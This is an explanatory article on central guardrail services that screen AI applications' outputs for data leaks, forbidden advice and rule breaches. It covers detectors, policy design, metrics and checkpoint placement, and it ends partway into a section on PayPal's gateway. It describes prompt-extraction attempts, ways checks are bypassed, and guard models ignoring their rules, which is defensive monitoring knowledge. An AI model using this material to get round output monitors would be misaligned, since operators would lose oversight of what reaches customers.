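# Central Guardrail Services for AI Applications: Detecting Suspicious and Non-Compliant Outputs at Runtime

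## What a central guardrail service is and how its parts fit together

A guardrail service is software that checks the inputs and outputs of AI applications against rules as the applications run. A central one serves many applications, so that each does not need its own checks. Most of these applications run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and developers cannot fully predict the text these models produce. Companies use guardrail services to stop personal data, forbidden advice or abuse from reaching customers, and to record how often that happens.

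Suppose a customer asks the assistant in a bank's mobile app why a transfer failed. The assistant looks up the wrong record and drafts a polite, fluent answer that contains another customer's account number.

### The path of one response

A checkpoint, the component that intercepts text, holds the draft before it reaches the customer and requests a verdict from the guardrail service. The checkpoint can sit in the application's own code, in a separate process next to it (a sidecar), or in a gateway, which is a shared proxy that applications send their model traffic through. The order of events is much the same in each case.

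Along with the draft, the checkpoint sends a few facts, such as the application's name and the logged-in customer's identity. The service passes all this to its detectors, which are rules or models that each examine text for one kind of problem. Account numbers have a fixed format, so a simple pattern will find one. *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) describes ready-made pattern detectors for credit card and social security numbers in Red Hat software. But a pattern match doesn't show whose number it is, and the assistant routinely quotes customers' own account numbers without harm. To catch this draft, the detector has to compare the number with the logged-in customer's accounts, which is why the checkpoint sends the customer's identity.

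Other detectors check the same draft for other problems. NVIDIA, for instance, offers separate small models to detect unsafe content, straying off topic and attempts to break a model's restrictions, with a layer that coordinates them. A language model used as a detector is called a guard model. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a single guard model at Uber that checks both the requests to an agent and its replies. The model receives each agent's rules as text, so many agents can share it. Some detectors return yes or no, while others return a score. The service acts when the score is above a threshold, which Red Hat's sample configuration sets at 0.5.

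The account detector reports that the bank's draft contains an account number that does not belong to this customer. The policy, a set of written and versioned rules, defines what counts as a violation and what happens when one occurs. IBM's guardrail system, described in *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), keeps detection strictly separate from the choice of action. Its detectors run in parallel without access to each other's results, and a policy manager receives all the findings together and selects the action. This allows rules that no single detector could apply. For example, a policy can permit people's names and mildly rude text but block a sentence that combines a name with hate.

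The policy can choose among several actions:

- Allow: the customer gets the draft as it stands.
- Redact: the number goes out as a row of asterisks. The rest of the answer would still describe a stranger's transfer, so redaction is not enough here.
- Replace: something harmless takes the place of the offending text. PayPal's gateway, which Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, document, has an elaborate version of this for prompts. It swaps sensitive values for realistic surrogates before a prompt leaves for an outside vendor, then restores the originals in the response.
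- Block: the customer gets a notice and none of the model's text.
- Hand to a person: the text waits until somebody approves it. IBM used its detectors this way on an open-source project, where a bot held suspect contributions until a triage team of about ten people had checked them.

The bank's policy prescribes blocking. The checkpoint discards the draft and shows the customer a message with a phone number to call.

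The service then records each check as an event containing the time, application, rule, verdict and action. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends adding an identifier for the policy version. Without it, it is hard to establish months later which rule was in force. Checks that let text through can also be recorded. In LiteLLM, a gateway product, a warning lets the request pass but appears in the logs and on the administrator's screen, while a blocking verdict rejects the request and returns the rule's identifier, according to LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails*.

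Events from all the applications go to one dashboard. An alert is an event, or a group of them, that someone has to act on. An alert about a single wrong account number might go to the privacy team. Thirty wrong numbers in an hour from the same assistant suggest that its customer lookup is broken and an engineer needs to fix it.

Policies reach the service through a central control plane, which stores them, distributes them and shows their state. Customer traffic does not pass through it. In PayPal's system, administrators edit rules in the control plane, and the machines on the request path regularly fetch the latest version. If a new version fails to load, they keep the last good one. Administrators can see both the revision they saved and the revision the gateway is enforcing, which may differ for a while. New rules usually start in shadow mode, in which the service runs them on real traffic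 and records their verdicts without enforcing them. PayPal and Uber both do this.

### The bank in numbers

The bank and its figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy. It has 20 AI applications, including the customer assistant, a tool that drafts replies to complaints and a summariser for call-centre staff. Together they produce 1,000,000 responses a day. One in 2,000 breaks policy, which makes 500 violations a day. A real bank would not know the number of violations and would have to estimate it by having people read a sample of responses.

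Three measures describe how well a service finds the 500. Recall is the share of real violations that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real violations.

A very small test shows how these measures relate. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports on a text-matching guardrail that checked 29 labelled drafts, with a recall of 0.688, a false-block rate of 0.308 and a precision of 0.733. These figures are consistent with the guardrail stopping 11 of 16 bad drafts (recall) and 4 of 13 good ones (false-block rate), so that 11 of the 15 drafts it stopped were bad (precision). With so few drafts, one different result could shift any of these figures by several percentage points, so the test illustrates the measures but is poor evidence about text matching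 in general.

Sources use different names for these metrics. Pal and colleagues report a "false-approved rate", which is 100% minus recall, and a "false-blocked rate", which is the false positive rate. The best configuration they tested had a false-approved rate of 4.7%, or a recall of 95.3%.

Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision depends on how rare violations are. DeLuca and colleagues tested a detector for text about self-harm on material from that same open-source project. On one type of text, it had a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of only 0.24%, but its precision was 37.5%, or three real cases for every five false alarms. Almost all the texts were harmless, so even the small share wrongly flagged outnumbered the real cases. With the same two rates, the bank's service would flag all 500 violations and about 2,400 harmless responses a day, so roughly one flag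 in six would be real.

### Non-compliant and suspicious

An output is non-compliant if it breaks a stated rule, and suspicious if it is a sign of attack or malfunction but breaks no rule by itself. People often use the words interchangeably, but a service that treats them the same will block outputs it should only monitor.

If the complaints tool promises a customer a refund that it has no authority to promise, the letter violates policy, even though it reads well and nobody attacked the system. Other conversations probably need review even when every reply complies with the rules. For example, a user might ask the customer assistant, in eleven different wordings, to reveal its instructions, and it might decline each time. Someone should probably also check an assistant that suddenly starts answering English questions in Portuguese.

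Some evidence suggests that rule-breaking without an attack is harder to spot than an attack. Pal and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,180 messages, most of them synthetic, for four kinds of agent, including a banking one. A guard model with only a general description of the agent caught 92.6% of the attacks but 57.3% of the messages that fell outside the agent's job. With a list of permitted purposes, which the researchers revised once after inspecting the errors, it caught 93.5% of those out-of-scope messages. The test somewhat favours the list, since the researchers based the labels on it and the model without it lacked the criteria used to label the messages. But a guard model at the bank would be in much the same position without the bank's rules. Attempts to override a model's instructions look much the same everywhere, but only the bank's rules show that a refund promise is forbidden.

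A broken rule can justify blocking a response immediately, but suspicious signs usually mean more as they accumulate. For this reason, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes keeping a running risk score for the whole conversation alongside the verdict on each turn. The paper presents its ways of deploying this as hypotheses that still need testing.

### What it adds to other safeguards

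Developers already train most commercial models to refuse some requests. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) calls these trained refusals internal safeguards, and contrasts them with external ones that monitor or filter the text around the model. According to *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), training improves a model's default behaviour, and runtime guardrails add protection against failures in use. Training cannot help much with the bank's draft, because the model's developer doesn't know the bank's refund rules and the model cannot learn in training which account belongs to the person now logged in. Changing an external rule also requires no retraining.

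An application also gives its model standing instructions, called the system prompt. The bank should write "never reveal another customer's data" there, but the model may not follow the instruction, and a user may find wording that gets around it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises against relying on the system prompt for control. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes an independent system that inspects the output as preferable, because neither training nor prompting guarantees compliance.

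Ordinary application monitoring measures whether software is up, how fast it responds and how often it fails. The bank's draft is a success by those measures because the model answered promptly and without an error. More specialised tools score the text itself, for toxicity or invented facts, but often after delivery. An after-the-fact check works on a copy of the text and does not delay it. An inline check must finish before the text reaches its recipient, so only an inline check could have stopped the account number from being delivered.

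The difference is clearest when a component fails. If the component that makes access decisions at PayPal goes down, the gateway rejects requests, which engineers call failing closed. If the metrics component goes down, traffic continues as before, which is called failing open. Sasidharan and colleagues chose this deliberately, because requests let through without an access decision would bypass the data-protection rules, whereas missing statistics don't harm customers.

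Monitoring tools can also miss the absence of a guardrail. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a governance platform and compares it with competing products, argues that those products examine properties of the output but cannot confirm that a guardrail was active when the model produced it. The comparison comes from a party with a product to promote, but the problem is real, because a dashboard can show no alerts either when an application behaves well or when its checkpoint is switched off.

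### Where the idea comes from

These services combine three older practices. One is runtime verification, a computer science technique that monitors a program's actual behaviour against a formal specification, because it is often impossible to prove in advance that the program will always behave correctly. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) applies this technique to language models by treating the model as an opaque component. A monitor can supervise the model's outputs even though nobody can verify its internal reasoning.

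The classifiers in guardrail services came from content moderation. Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API score text for abuse and similar harms, and Meta's Llama Guard uses a language model to do the same.

Data-loss prevention comes from corporate security, where software has long scanned outgoing mail and files for card numbers and confidential documents. PayPal's gateway uses it to scan prompts sent to outside vendors. The same technique can find the bank's account number, which was on its way to a customer.

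### Why organisations centralise

Each of the bank's 20 teams could write its own checks instead of using a shared service, and many companies start that way. Hirata writes in *Enforce Content Policies at the Gateway with AI Gateway Guardrails*, a post for the open-source project MLflow, that this usually leads to duplicated logic, inconsistent enforcement and gaps where a new service bypasses the rules. PayPal reports that before it had a gateway, each application logged its traffic and protected its data in its own way, and the security and finance departments had no single place to observe or control any of it. Uber also built a shared service, AI Guard, which intercepts language-model traffic across its products and was the subject of an RSA Conference session.

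With a shared service, the bank's complaints tool and customer assistant use the same definition of "another customer's account number". The service also keeps a single record, so if an auditor asks how many such numbers it stopped in March, somebody can run a query instead of writing to 20 teams and reconciling 20 log formats. When the bank introduces a new format for account numbers, one person updates one detector. Without the service, 20 codebases with separate release schedules would need the same change, and some applications would miss the new numbers until the last team finished.

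## Writing rules that a machine can check

A shared service can only enforce rules written precisely enough for software to apply, and most obligations don't start out that way. The bank's compliance manual forbids personal investment advice to customers, and a trained employee knows roughly what that covers. For a detector, the rule must specify which applications it covers, what counts as advice, and what should happen when a reply contains some.

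### From an obligation to a rule

Rules are easier to check and maintain when they all have the same fields. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, used language models to convert policy documents into records of this kind. Each record holds a rule's scope, the harm it addresses, its conditions and exceptions, what it requires and what evidence would show compliance. It also points back to the clause it came from. To run the rule in a live service, the bank needs to add an action, an owner and a version. Its rule on investment advice might look like this:

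| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Compliance manual, chapter on investment services |
| Scope | Replies that go to customers, from any application. Customers' own questions are outside it. |
| Definition | The reply recommends that the customer buy, sell, keep or switch an investment, or presents one as suitable for them. |
| Exceptions | General explanations, charges and other product facts, offers to book an adviser |
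| Action | Customer assistant: block and offer an appointment. Complaints tool: hold the draft for a member of staff. |
| Owner | Head of investment compliance |
| Version | INV-3, version 4, with the date and reason for the last change |

The definition is invented. The legal meaning of investment advice differs between countries, and the bank's lawyers would have to supply the real one.

The rule also needs examples, especially ones close to the line:

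- Violation: "At 58, you'd be better off moving your shares into our bond fund."
- Violation: "I can't give advice, but most people in your position would sell." The disclaimer makes no difference, because the customer still gets a recommendation.
- Allowed: "A bond fund lends to governments and companies, and its value can fall."
- Allowed: "I can't tell you whether to sell. Would you like to book a call with an adviser?"

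Some guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, accept a rule like this as plain text. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the organisation ROOST, recommends writing the policy in four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and four to six short examples, including both violations and acceptable content. Early testing suggested that a length of 400 to 600 tokens, very roughly 300 to 450 words, works best.

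Other products limit what a rule can express. In Amazon's cloud, administrators can ban a topic by describing it in up to 200 characters. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* uses investment advice as its example. The sample definition covers "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations" about allocating funds, and the sample phrases include a question about whether stocks are better than bonds. This would suit a bank that wants its assistant to avoid the subject altogether, but the bank in this example wants its assistant to explain what a bond fund is, and AWS tells administrators not to write exceptions into a definition. The bank would have to use a narrower definition or give this rule to a guard model that accepts exceptions.

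Limited evidence suggests that rules converted this way reduce violations. Datla and colleagues enforced three such rules from HIPAA, the US health privacy law, on an assistant's replies to 60 prompts, 40 of which were disguised or combined several requests. The share of replies that broke a rule fell from 34% to 5%. The true size of the effect is uncertain because the test used few prompts and a language model judged the replies.

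### Classes of violation

Most output rules fall into six classes. The right-hand column matters when writing them, because some rules can't be applied if the checkpoint sends only the reply.

| Class | Example at the bank | What the check needs besides the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The assistant quotes another customer's account number | The logged-in customer's identity and accounts |
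| Harmful content | The call summariser adds a racist remark about the caller | Usually nothing |
| Off-topic answers | The assistant writes a customer's school essay | A list of the assistant's tasks |
| Claims unsupported by the source documents | The assistant quotes a savings rate of 4.5% when the rate sheet has 3.9% | The rate sheet |
| Unauthorised advice or commitments | The complaints tool promises a refund | The bank's rules on who may promise what |
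| Disclosed internal instructions | The assistant prints its system prompt | The system prompt |

*Overview of Guardrails*, from Singapore's government technology agency GovTech, has a similar list but no class for unauthorised advice or commitments. That is understandable in general guidance, since rules on advice and commitments depend on the organisation. For harmful content, an organisation can often start from existing definitions. GovTech's moderation model LionGuard, for example, has seven categories, including hate, harassment and self-harm. GovTech built it for Singapore because general moderation models may not fit local conditions.

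One reply can belong to two classes. For example, an assistant that promises a customer the wrong savings rate makes both an unsupported claim and an unauthorised commitment. OpenAI recommends defining which violation is dominant in such cases. Otherwise the bank may count the same mistake under different classes from one week to the next.

### Lists of what is allowed and what is forbidden

A rule can forbid something, as the investment rule does, or it can list what an application may do and reject everything else. Pal and colleagues call the line between what an agent may and may not do its functional boundary, and they compare defining it with an allowlist, a blocklist, or both.

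An allowlist stops requests that nobody thought to forbid, such as the school essay, but also legitimate ones that nobody thought to list. If the bank's list covers payments, cards and savings, a customer who wants to report a death in the family may get a refusal. A blocklist would allow that customer's request, but it would also allow the essay unless someone had thought to forbid it.

Uber drafts each agent's allowlist using a language model that specialises in code. The model analyses the agent's implementation, including its tools, data sources and system prompt, to identify which kinds of request the agent supports. The draft also draws on the product specification. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, and the team adds legitimate requests that the draft missed. The blocklist starts from known attack techniques and kinds of request outside the agent's job. Requests and replies each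 have an allowlist and a blocklist, so each agent has four lists. The blocklist for replies includes promises of abilities the agent does not have.

This saves a lot of writing, but code and traffic show what an agent can do and what people ask of it, which may be more than it should do. If the bank's assistant still has a fund-comparison tool from an abandoned pilot, the code analysis will probably list fund comparison as a supported task, and someone who knows the bank's obligations has to remove it from the list. At Uber, a person reviews every policy before it takes effect.

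Uber also looks for entries that overlap between the two lists, because they give the guard model conflicting evidence. Suppose the bank allows "questions about investment accounts" and forbids "investment advice". A reply to "should I move my savings into a fund?" fits both. The bank can narrow the allowed entry to "explain the features and charges of investment accounts, and book adviser appointments". Each task then falls under one rule, as Pal and colleagues intend.

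In Uber's benchmark, a refined allowlist alone was more accurate than an allowlist and blocklist together. This supports giving each of the bank's applications an allowlist that defines its job and a short blocklist for problems that could arise within that job, such as giving advice during a conversation about funds.

The policy also has to cover text that is partly allowed, such as a message in which a customer asks for both a balance and a poem. Uber's guardrail blocked most messages of this kind. Its measured false positive rate was 3.6% when the researchers labelled them as forbidden and 17.1% when they labelled them as allowed.

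### A minimum for every application

Some rules should apply to all 20 of the bank's applications, and others to only one. Organisations usually set a minimum set of rules that application teams may tighten but not loosen. The bank's minimum might cover other customers' data, harmful content, internal instructions and investment advice. The complaints team then adds its ban on promising refunds. Uber similarly keeps one central blocklist of common attacks for every agent and separate lists for each agent's job.

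Cloud providers enforce the minimum in different ways. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes separate safeguards for the organisation, for individual accounts such as a department's, and for the application. All three apply at once. If the organisation and an application configure the same control differently, the more restrictive version applies, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*.

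Google checks templates against a minimum, which it calls the floor, when someone edits the configuration. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that nobody can create or update a template that is less strict than the floor. However, a project's settings take precedence over those of the folder that contains it, so a minimum set on a folder may not hold in a project with its own settings. The bank should set its minimum for the whole organisation, then try to bypass it from a test project.

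Tightening a blocklist means adding entries, while tightening an allowlist means removing them. The service should therefore enforce every layer's prohibitions and permit a task only if no layer excludes it.

A fixed minimum is awkward when an application has a good reason to differ. A tool for the bank's licensed advisers, for example, would have to discuss recommendations, but its team could not lift an organisation-wide ban. The investment rule avoids this problem because it applies only to replies to customers. A rule without a clear scope should probably stay out of the minimum.

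### How rules go wrong

A rule such as "Assistants should generally avoid inappropriate financial guidance" leaves the detector to decide what "generally" and "inappropriate" mean. OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. Defining the main term may not be enough. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a policy that clearly defines harmful content but leaves open how harmful it must be to justify removal. A model that has to return a verdict must pick an interpretation. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) notes that legislators sometimes leave terms open so that a law can adapt. In a guardrail, the guard model interprets the open terms, and the rule's owner may never learn how it did so.

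Other obligations are clear enough, but no detector can check them in a reply. Datla and colleagues extracted 427 distinct rules from sources that included the EU AI Act, HIPAA and Microsoft's responsible AI standard. Their software classed 58.8% as testable in some way, but only 50 rules, or 12%, as testable by looking at inputs and outputs. Those 50 included 31 of the 77 rules from HIPAA but none of the 51 from the AI Act. For example, a chatbot's replies don't show whether a provider met a duty to document why it needed certain data. The bank has a similar problem with "Treat customers fairly", since unfairness may show only when someone compares the replies to many customers. Such duties need other checks, on logs, configuration or samples that people read, and the bank shouldn't list them as covered by the guardrail.

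Rules can also contradict each other. One might require the assistant to answer every question about a product the customer holds, while INV-3 forbids it to answer "should I sell it?". The policy has to state which rule takes precedence. Software can find some of these conflicts in advance. Datla and colleagues translate rules into logical constraints, then use a solver to search for pairs of rules with overlapping scope where one requires what the other forbids. The check is only as reliable as the translation, which sometimes blurred the difference between "may", "should" and "shall".

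Even consistent rules are hard to apply when they depend on one another. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a policy and a conversation and asked which rules the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. That fell to 35.3% with exceptions and conditional requirements added, and to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policies in invented terminology to test whether models can follow unfamiliar rules. The measure is strict, because one missed rule makes the whole answer wrong, and newer models may do better. Still, these results are a reason to write an exception only when narrowing the definition won't work.

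A guard model may not be using the rule at all. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting from the policy whichever rule a conversation had broken, which should have changed the verdict to safe. With DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to follow supplied policies, the verdict changed in only 36% of cases. Shuffling the list of rules also cut its accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. *LPG* promotes its own guard model, but anyone can repeat both tests on their own service. The paper recommends that guard models cite the clause behind each verdict, which at least lets a reviewer check the claim.

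The deletion test matters most when an application changes. Pal and colleagues note that production agents often get new prompts, tools and data sources, and that their rules have to be updated to match. If the bank gets permission to offer automated advice, INV-3 will block the new service until someone amends the rule. The blocking may continue even then if the guard model's decisions never depended on the rule's text. A missing rule is harder to notice than an outdated one. For example, an assistant that gains the ability to open accounts can make commitments that nobody considered when writing its lists. The bank can reduce this risk by requiring the rule's owner to review the lists before any release that adds a tool or a data source.

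### Two people, 100 outputs

Before a rule goes live, two people can expose much of its vague wording by separately labeling the same 100 outputs, using only the written rule, and then comparing their answers. The outputs should come mostly from conversations about savings and investments, because with one violation in 2,000 responses, a random 100 would probably contain none.

Suppose the results for INV-3 are as follows:

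| | Second person: violation | Second person: allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First person: violation | 20 | 10 |
| First person: allowed | 8 | 62 |

The two people agree on 82 of the 100 outputs, but some of that agreement is due to chance. The first person flagged 30% and the second 28%, so by chance alone they would both flag 8.4% (0.30 × 0.28) and both allow 50.4% (0.70 × 0.72), for a total of 58.8%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.82 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) = 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction matters most when violations are rare. If each person flagged only one output out of 100, and not the same one, they would agree on 98% but have a kappa of about zero.

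For comparison, two raters working for Datla and colleagues practised on 30 items, then reached 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule and 0.76 on whether a rule was testable, but only 0.64 on which harm it addressed. Their task was different, so these numbers are only a rough guide to what careful people achieve.

The 18 disagreements are more useful than the score. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) had three senior content reviewers rate machine-written rules, and it treats remaining disagreement as a sign of where the rules need tighter boundaries. At the bank, many of the 18 might be replies like "Customers of your age often hold more bonds than shares", which one person read as a fact and the other as a hint. The rule's owner decides which it is, adds the sentence to the rule's examples and issues version 5. The same two people then label 100 new replies.

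It also helps to know whether people read the rule differently or can't find an answer in it. For each case, Dong and colleagues ask raters whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. A rater who answers "yes" then "no" scores 1, one who answers "no" then "yes" scores 0, and one who answers "no" to both scores 0.5. If p is the average score, the disagreement on that case is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone is sure and agrees, 0.64 when raters split four to one, and 1 when they split evenly. A rule's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all the cases. The method also identified policies that sounded decisive but divided raters, whereas a language model asked simply to rate their ambiguity did not. The evidence is preliminary, and the researchers compared simulated raters with real people in only one subject area.

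Once the two people agree, the guard model should label the same outputs, because it may still apply the rule differently. Dong and colleagues cite work by Clifford and colleagues (2026) in which different interpreters of the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. The bank should also keep the labelled outputs and have the guard model label them again after every edit to the rule, however small. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), even minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter a model's decisions on the same content.

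## Where to place the checks: in the application, beside it, or at a shared gateway

A checkpoint can enforce a rule only on text that passes through it, and a reply passes through several pieces of software before a customer reads it. At the bank, a model returns a draft, often from a vendor's servers. The assistant's code may then shorten the draft, add a table or insert a balance from the bank's database. The assistant's server sends the result to the customer's phone. The bank can put its checkpoint at any of these points. The location determines which version of the text the detectors receive, what other information they have about the conversation, and how easily a developer can leave the check out.

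In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compared eight arrangements of controls for AI agents. They found that a control checks only what passes through its location, and that no single location gave both broad coverage and rich content.

Most systems run their checks in one or more of four places: a library inside the application, a sidecar, a shared checking service that applications call over an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), and a gateway that carries all model traffic.

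### A library inside the application

With a library, the application checks text within its own process. When a customer asks a question, the assistant's code passes it to the library, which runs its detectors and reports whether the question is acceptable. If it is, the code calls the model and passes the draft answer to the library as well before replying. Guardrails AI is one such library. According to DeLuca and colleagues, a developer writes a specification of the rules, creates a guard from it and wraps the guard around the call to the model.

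A library inside the application gives a detector more context than any other placement. It runs where the application keeps its data, so it can use the logged-in customer's identity, the rate sheet and the system prompt. It can also check the exact reply the customer will read, after the application's code has made its last edit.

The drawback of a library is that every team has to remember to use it. Suppose a developer on the complaints team adds a second call to the model, to write a short summary at the top of each letter, and forgets to wrap it. The application keeps working and the letters go out with an unchecked paragraph. The central team has no way of noticing, because the library produces no event for a check that never ran.

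Updates are slow for a similar reason. A library can fetch new rules while the application runs, so rewording INV-3, the bank's rule on investment advice, needs no new release. But adding a new kind of detector or fixing a bug takes 20 releases at the bank. Teams that work in different programming languages also need different versions of the library.

Simple checks that run inside the application's process take almost no time. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed such checks over 10,000 calls with a simulated model. The slowest kind, which used patterns to search the prompt for sensitive text, averaged about 0.24 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took less than about 0.4 milliseconds.

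Guard models are harder to fit into a library. The one Pal and colleagues chose for Uber has about 30 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they occupy roughly 30 gigabytes of memory. If each of the bank's 20 applications loaded its own copy, the copies would take up 600 gigabytes, and more if an application ran on several machines. A library therefore suits patterns and small classifiers, but it usually has to call a shared service to run a guard model.

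### A sidecar beside the application

Each copy of an application has its own sidecar. The assistant sends its request to the model as usual, but the bank's platform routes it first to the sidecar, which applies its rules and forwards the request. The model's draft comes back the same way, and the sidecar can hold it until the checks finish.

The sidecar receives only the contents of those messages, not the application's memory. So if it is to check account numbers, the assistant's developers have to attach the customer's identity to each request, even though the check runs outside their code.

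Teams are much less likely to forget the check when it runs in a sidecar, because the platform team can have the deployment system add one to every application automatically. A team could still bypass the check by running an application outside the platform or by opening a connection that the routing rules don't cover.

The platform team can also update sidecars without changing any application's code. But if each of the bank's applications runs in ten copies, someone has to replace and monitor 200 sidecars, and during each update some will run the old version and others the new one.

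Each message also takes a little longer. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (2026) measured the delay from Envoy, a widely used proxy, in a test application with a rule that only chose where to send each request. Envoy added about 3.3 milliseconds, including 1.8 for parsing the web protocol, 0.5 for moving data between processes, and about 0.2 for enforcing the rule. The test ran one proxy per machine instead of one per application, so the numbers are only a rough guide to sidecars. They suggest that with a simple rule, most of the delay comes from intercepting the message rather than checking it.

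Organisations that already run a service mesh, a set of proxies that carry traffic between their services, can add guardrail rules to those proxies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this reuses existing encryption, traffic management and monitoring. It also makes the security of the proxies more important. *Service Mesh Proxy Models for Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli, Butcher and Callaghan, 2024), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, analyses the threats to each arrangement of proxies and bases its recommendations on how much risk the application carries.

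### A shared checking service

When the checks sit beside the application, the application calls the model directly and receives a draft response. It then sends the draft to the checking service, waits for the result and acts on it. Traffic between the application and the model never passes through the service.

Singapore's government built Sentinel this way for its agencies. GovTech Singapore's *Quick Start* (2024) gives a sample request to run three filters on the text "repeat water non-stop". In the sample response, the text scores 0.98 for an attempt to break the model's restrictions, 0.29 for straying off topic, and 0 in every category of the moderation model LionGuard. The response includes these scores but no instruction to block anything. The application's developers choose the filters and decide how to act on the scores, so two agencies can use the same service and give their users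 very different protection.

Sentinel can check inputs and outputs, and many agencies share one installation, according to GovTech Singapore's *Features & Roadmap* (2025). Its maturity is less clear. The 2024 guide warned against connecting Sentinel to production systems and promised a production-grade version in 2025. However, GovTech Singapore's *Sentinel* (2025), last updated that May, still labels the service a "proof of concept". UNDP's *Responsible AI* describes pilots in which public-sector chatbots use Sentinel to flag, block or modify harmful replies.

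A checking service depends on what the caller sends. The German company Aleph Alpha offers the same guardrail pipeline inside its model API and as a separate check. The model API automatically adds the user's question to the model's reply. Aleph Alpha warns that callers using the separate check have to include the question themselves, or the guard model will judge the reply without seeing the question. At the bank, "Yes, I would do that now" is harmless after a question about changing a password, but it breaks INV-3 after "Should I sell my shares?"

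The application's developers can also forget to call the service, call it before the output's last edit, or ignore its verdict. But updates are easy, because the central team installs each new detector only once.

The delay is a network trip plus the time the detectors need, so running the service close to the applications shortens it. Pal and colleagues tried guard models behind outside vendors' APIs and found that network and serving overhead kept the models from consistently finishing within 100 milliseconds. The model Uber runs on its own infrastructure has a median latency of 95 milliseconds.

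#### Two services with separate detectors

The internal design of a checking service affects how easily it can grow. In Red Hat's TrustyAI, each detector runs on its own server, and a central component called the orchestrator holds their addresses. An administrator can add a detector by starting a server and listing it in the orchestrator's configuration. Another component can split long texts into pieces the detectors can handle.

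TrustyAI can check a piece of text on its own, as Sentinel does, or handle the whole exchange between the application and the model. For a whole exchange, the application sends the question to the orchestrator, which has a detector check it, calls the model, has the draft reply checked, and returns either the reply or a warning. In the basic arrangement, the application names the detectors it wants in each request, separately for inputs and outputs. Misiura and colleagues also describe an optional adapter that gives each configured detector server its own address, so an administrator can decide which checks an application gets by controlling which addresses it may call.

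Red Hat calls both this adapter and its pattern detectors sidecars, but they run next to the orchestrator, not next to each application. Anyone evaluating a product should therefore ask what its "sidecar" runs beside and how many copies run. TrustyAI starts one orchestrator by default, and if it failed, 20 applications sharing it would all stop.

In IBM's OneShield, the detectors, the policy manager and a store of reference documents sit behind a similar orchestrator. Applications can reach only the orchestrator, which keeps the other components off the wider network. A typical detector runs in five copies with 100 threads each, while the orchestrator and the policy manager, which do much less work, run in one copy each with 40 threads. The orchestrator waits for the slowest detector before it passes on the results. The slowest is usually the personal data detector, which took 0.521 milliseconds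 on average for prompts of up to 150 tokens (roughly 110 words). Its running time rises in proportion to the length of the text.

OneShield has run inside IBM since late 2023 and has typically handled thousands of requests a day, far below the bank's million. IBM applies it to live conversations and to data for training models, and the bot that screened contributions to an open-source project used it too. The bot examined more than 1,200 contributions, and the triage team confirmed potential violations in 8.25% of them. A gateway would not have received the training data or the contributions, because neither was traffic between an application and a model, but a service with an API can check any text sent to it.

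### A gateway that all model traffic crosses

With a gateway, the assistant sends its request to the gateway instead of directly to the vendor. The gateway identifies the caller, checks the prompt and forwards it to the model. The reply returns through the gateway, which can hold it for a check or pass it straight to the assistant.

A shared gateway gives one team access to every prompt and raw draft from all 20 applications, in a single format if the gateway translates between vendors. However, it does not receive the changes an application makes to the draft afterwards. Suppose the complaints tool asks the model for a letter with blanks and then fills in the account number from a database. If the database lookup is wrong, the letter contains a stranger's account number, but the gateway received only the version with a blank.

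A proxy between the application and the customer would receive the finished letter. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) proposes the name "generative application firewall" for a security layer in that position and uses "AI gateway" for one between the application and the model. Vendors use both terms loosely, so a buyer should ask which side of the application a product sits on.

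Developers can bypass a gateway by calling the vendor directly, and a written rule against this is weak protection. PayPal makes bypassing the gateway difficult by not giving applications any vendor keys. An application sends its request with an internal credential, and the gateway adds the vendor's credential. The same request sent directly to the vendor would lack the credential it needs. The bank would also need to watch for teams that open their own vendor accounts.

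Like a checking service, a shared gateway can be updated in one place. It takes a lot of engineering work, because every application depends on it for every answer. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which discusses gateways between AI agents and their tools, notes that one critical component ends up handling configuration changes, policy updates, keys and incident response. That component needs its own staff, monitoring and spare copies, and a clear decision about what happens when it fails.

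### PayPal's gateway

PayPal's gateway, built on Envoy, is an example of such a component at scale. Sasidharan and colleagues divide its work between two places according to what slows each task down.

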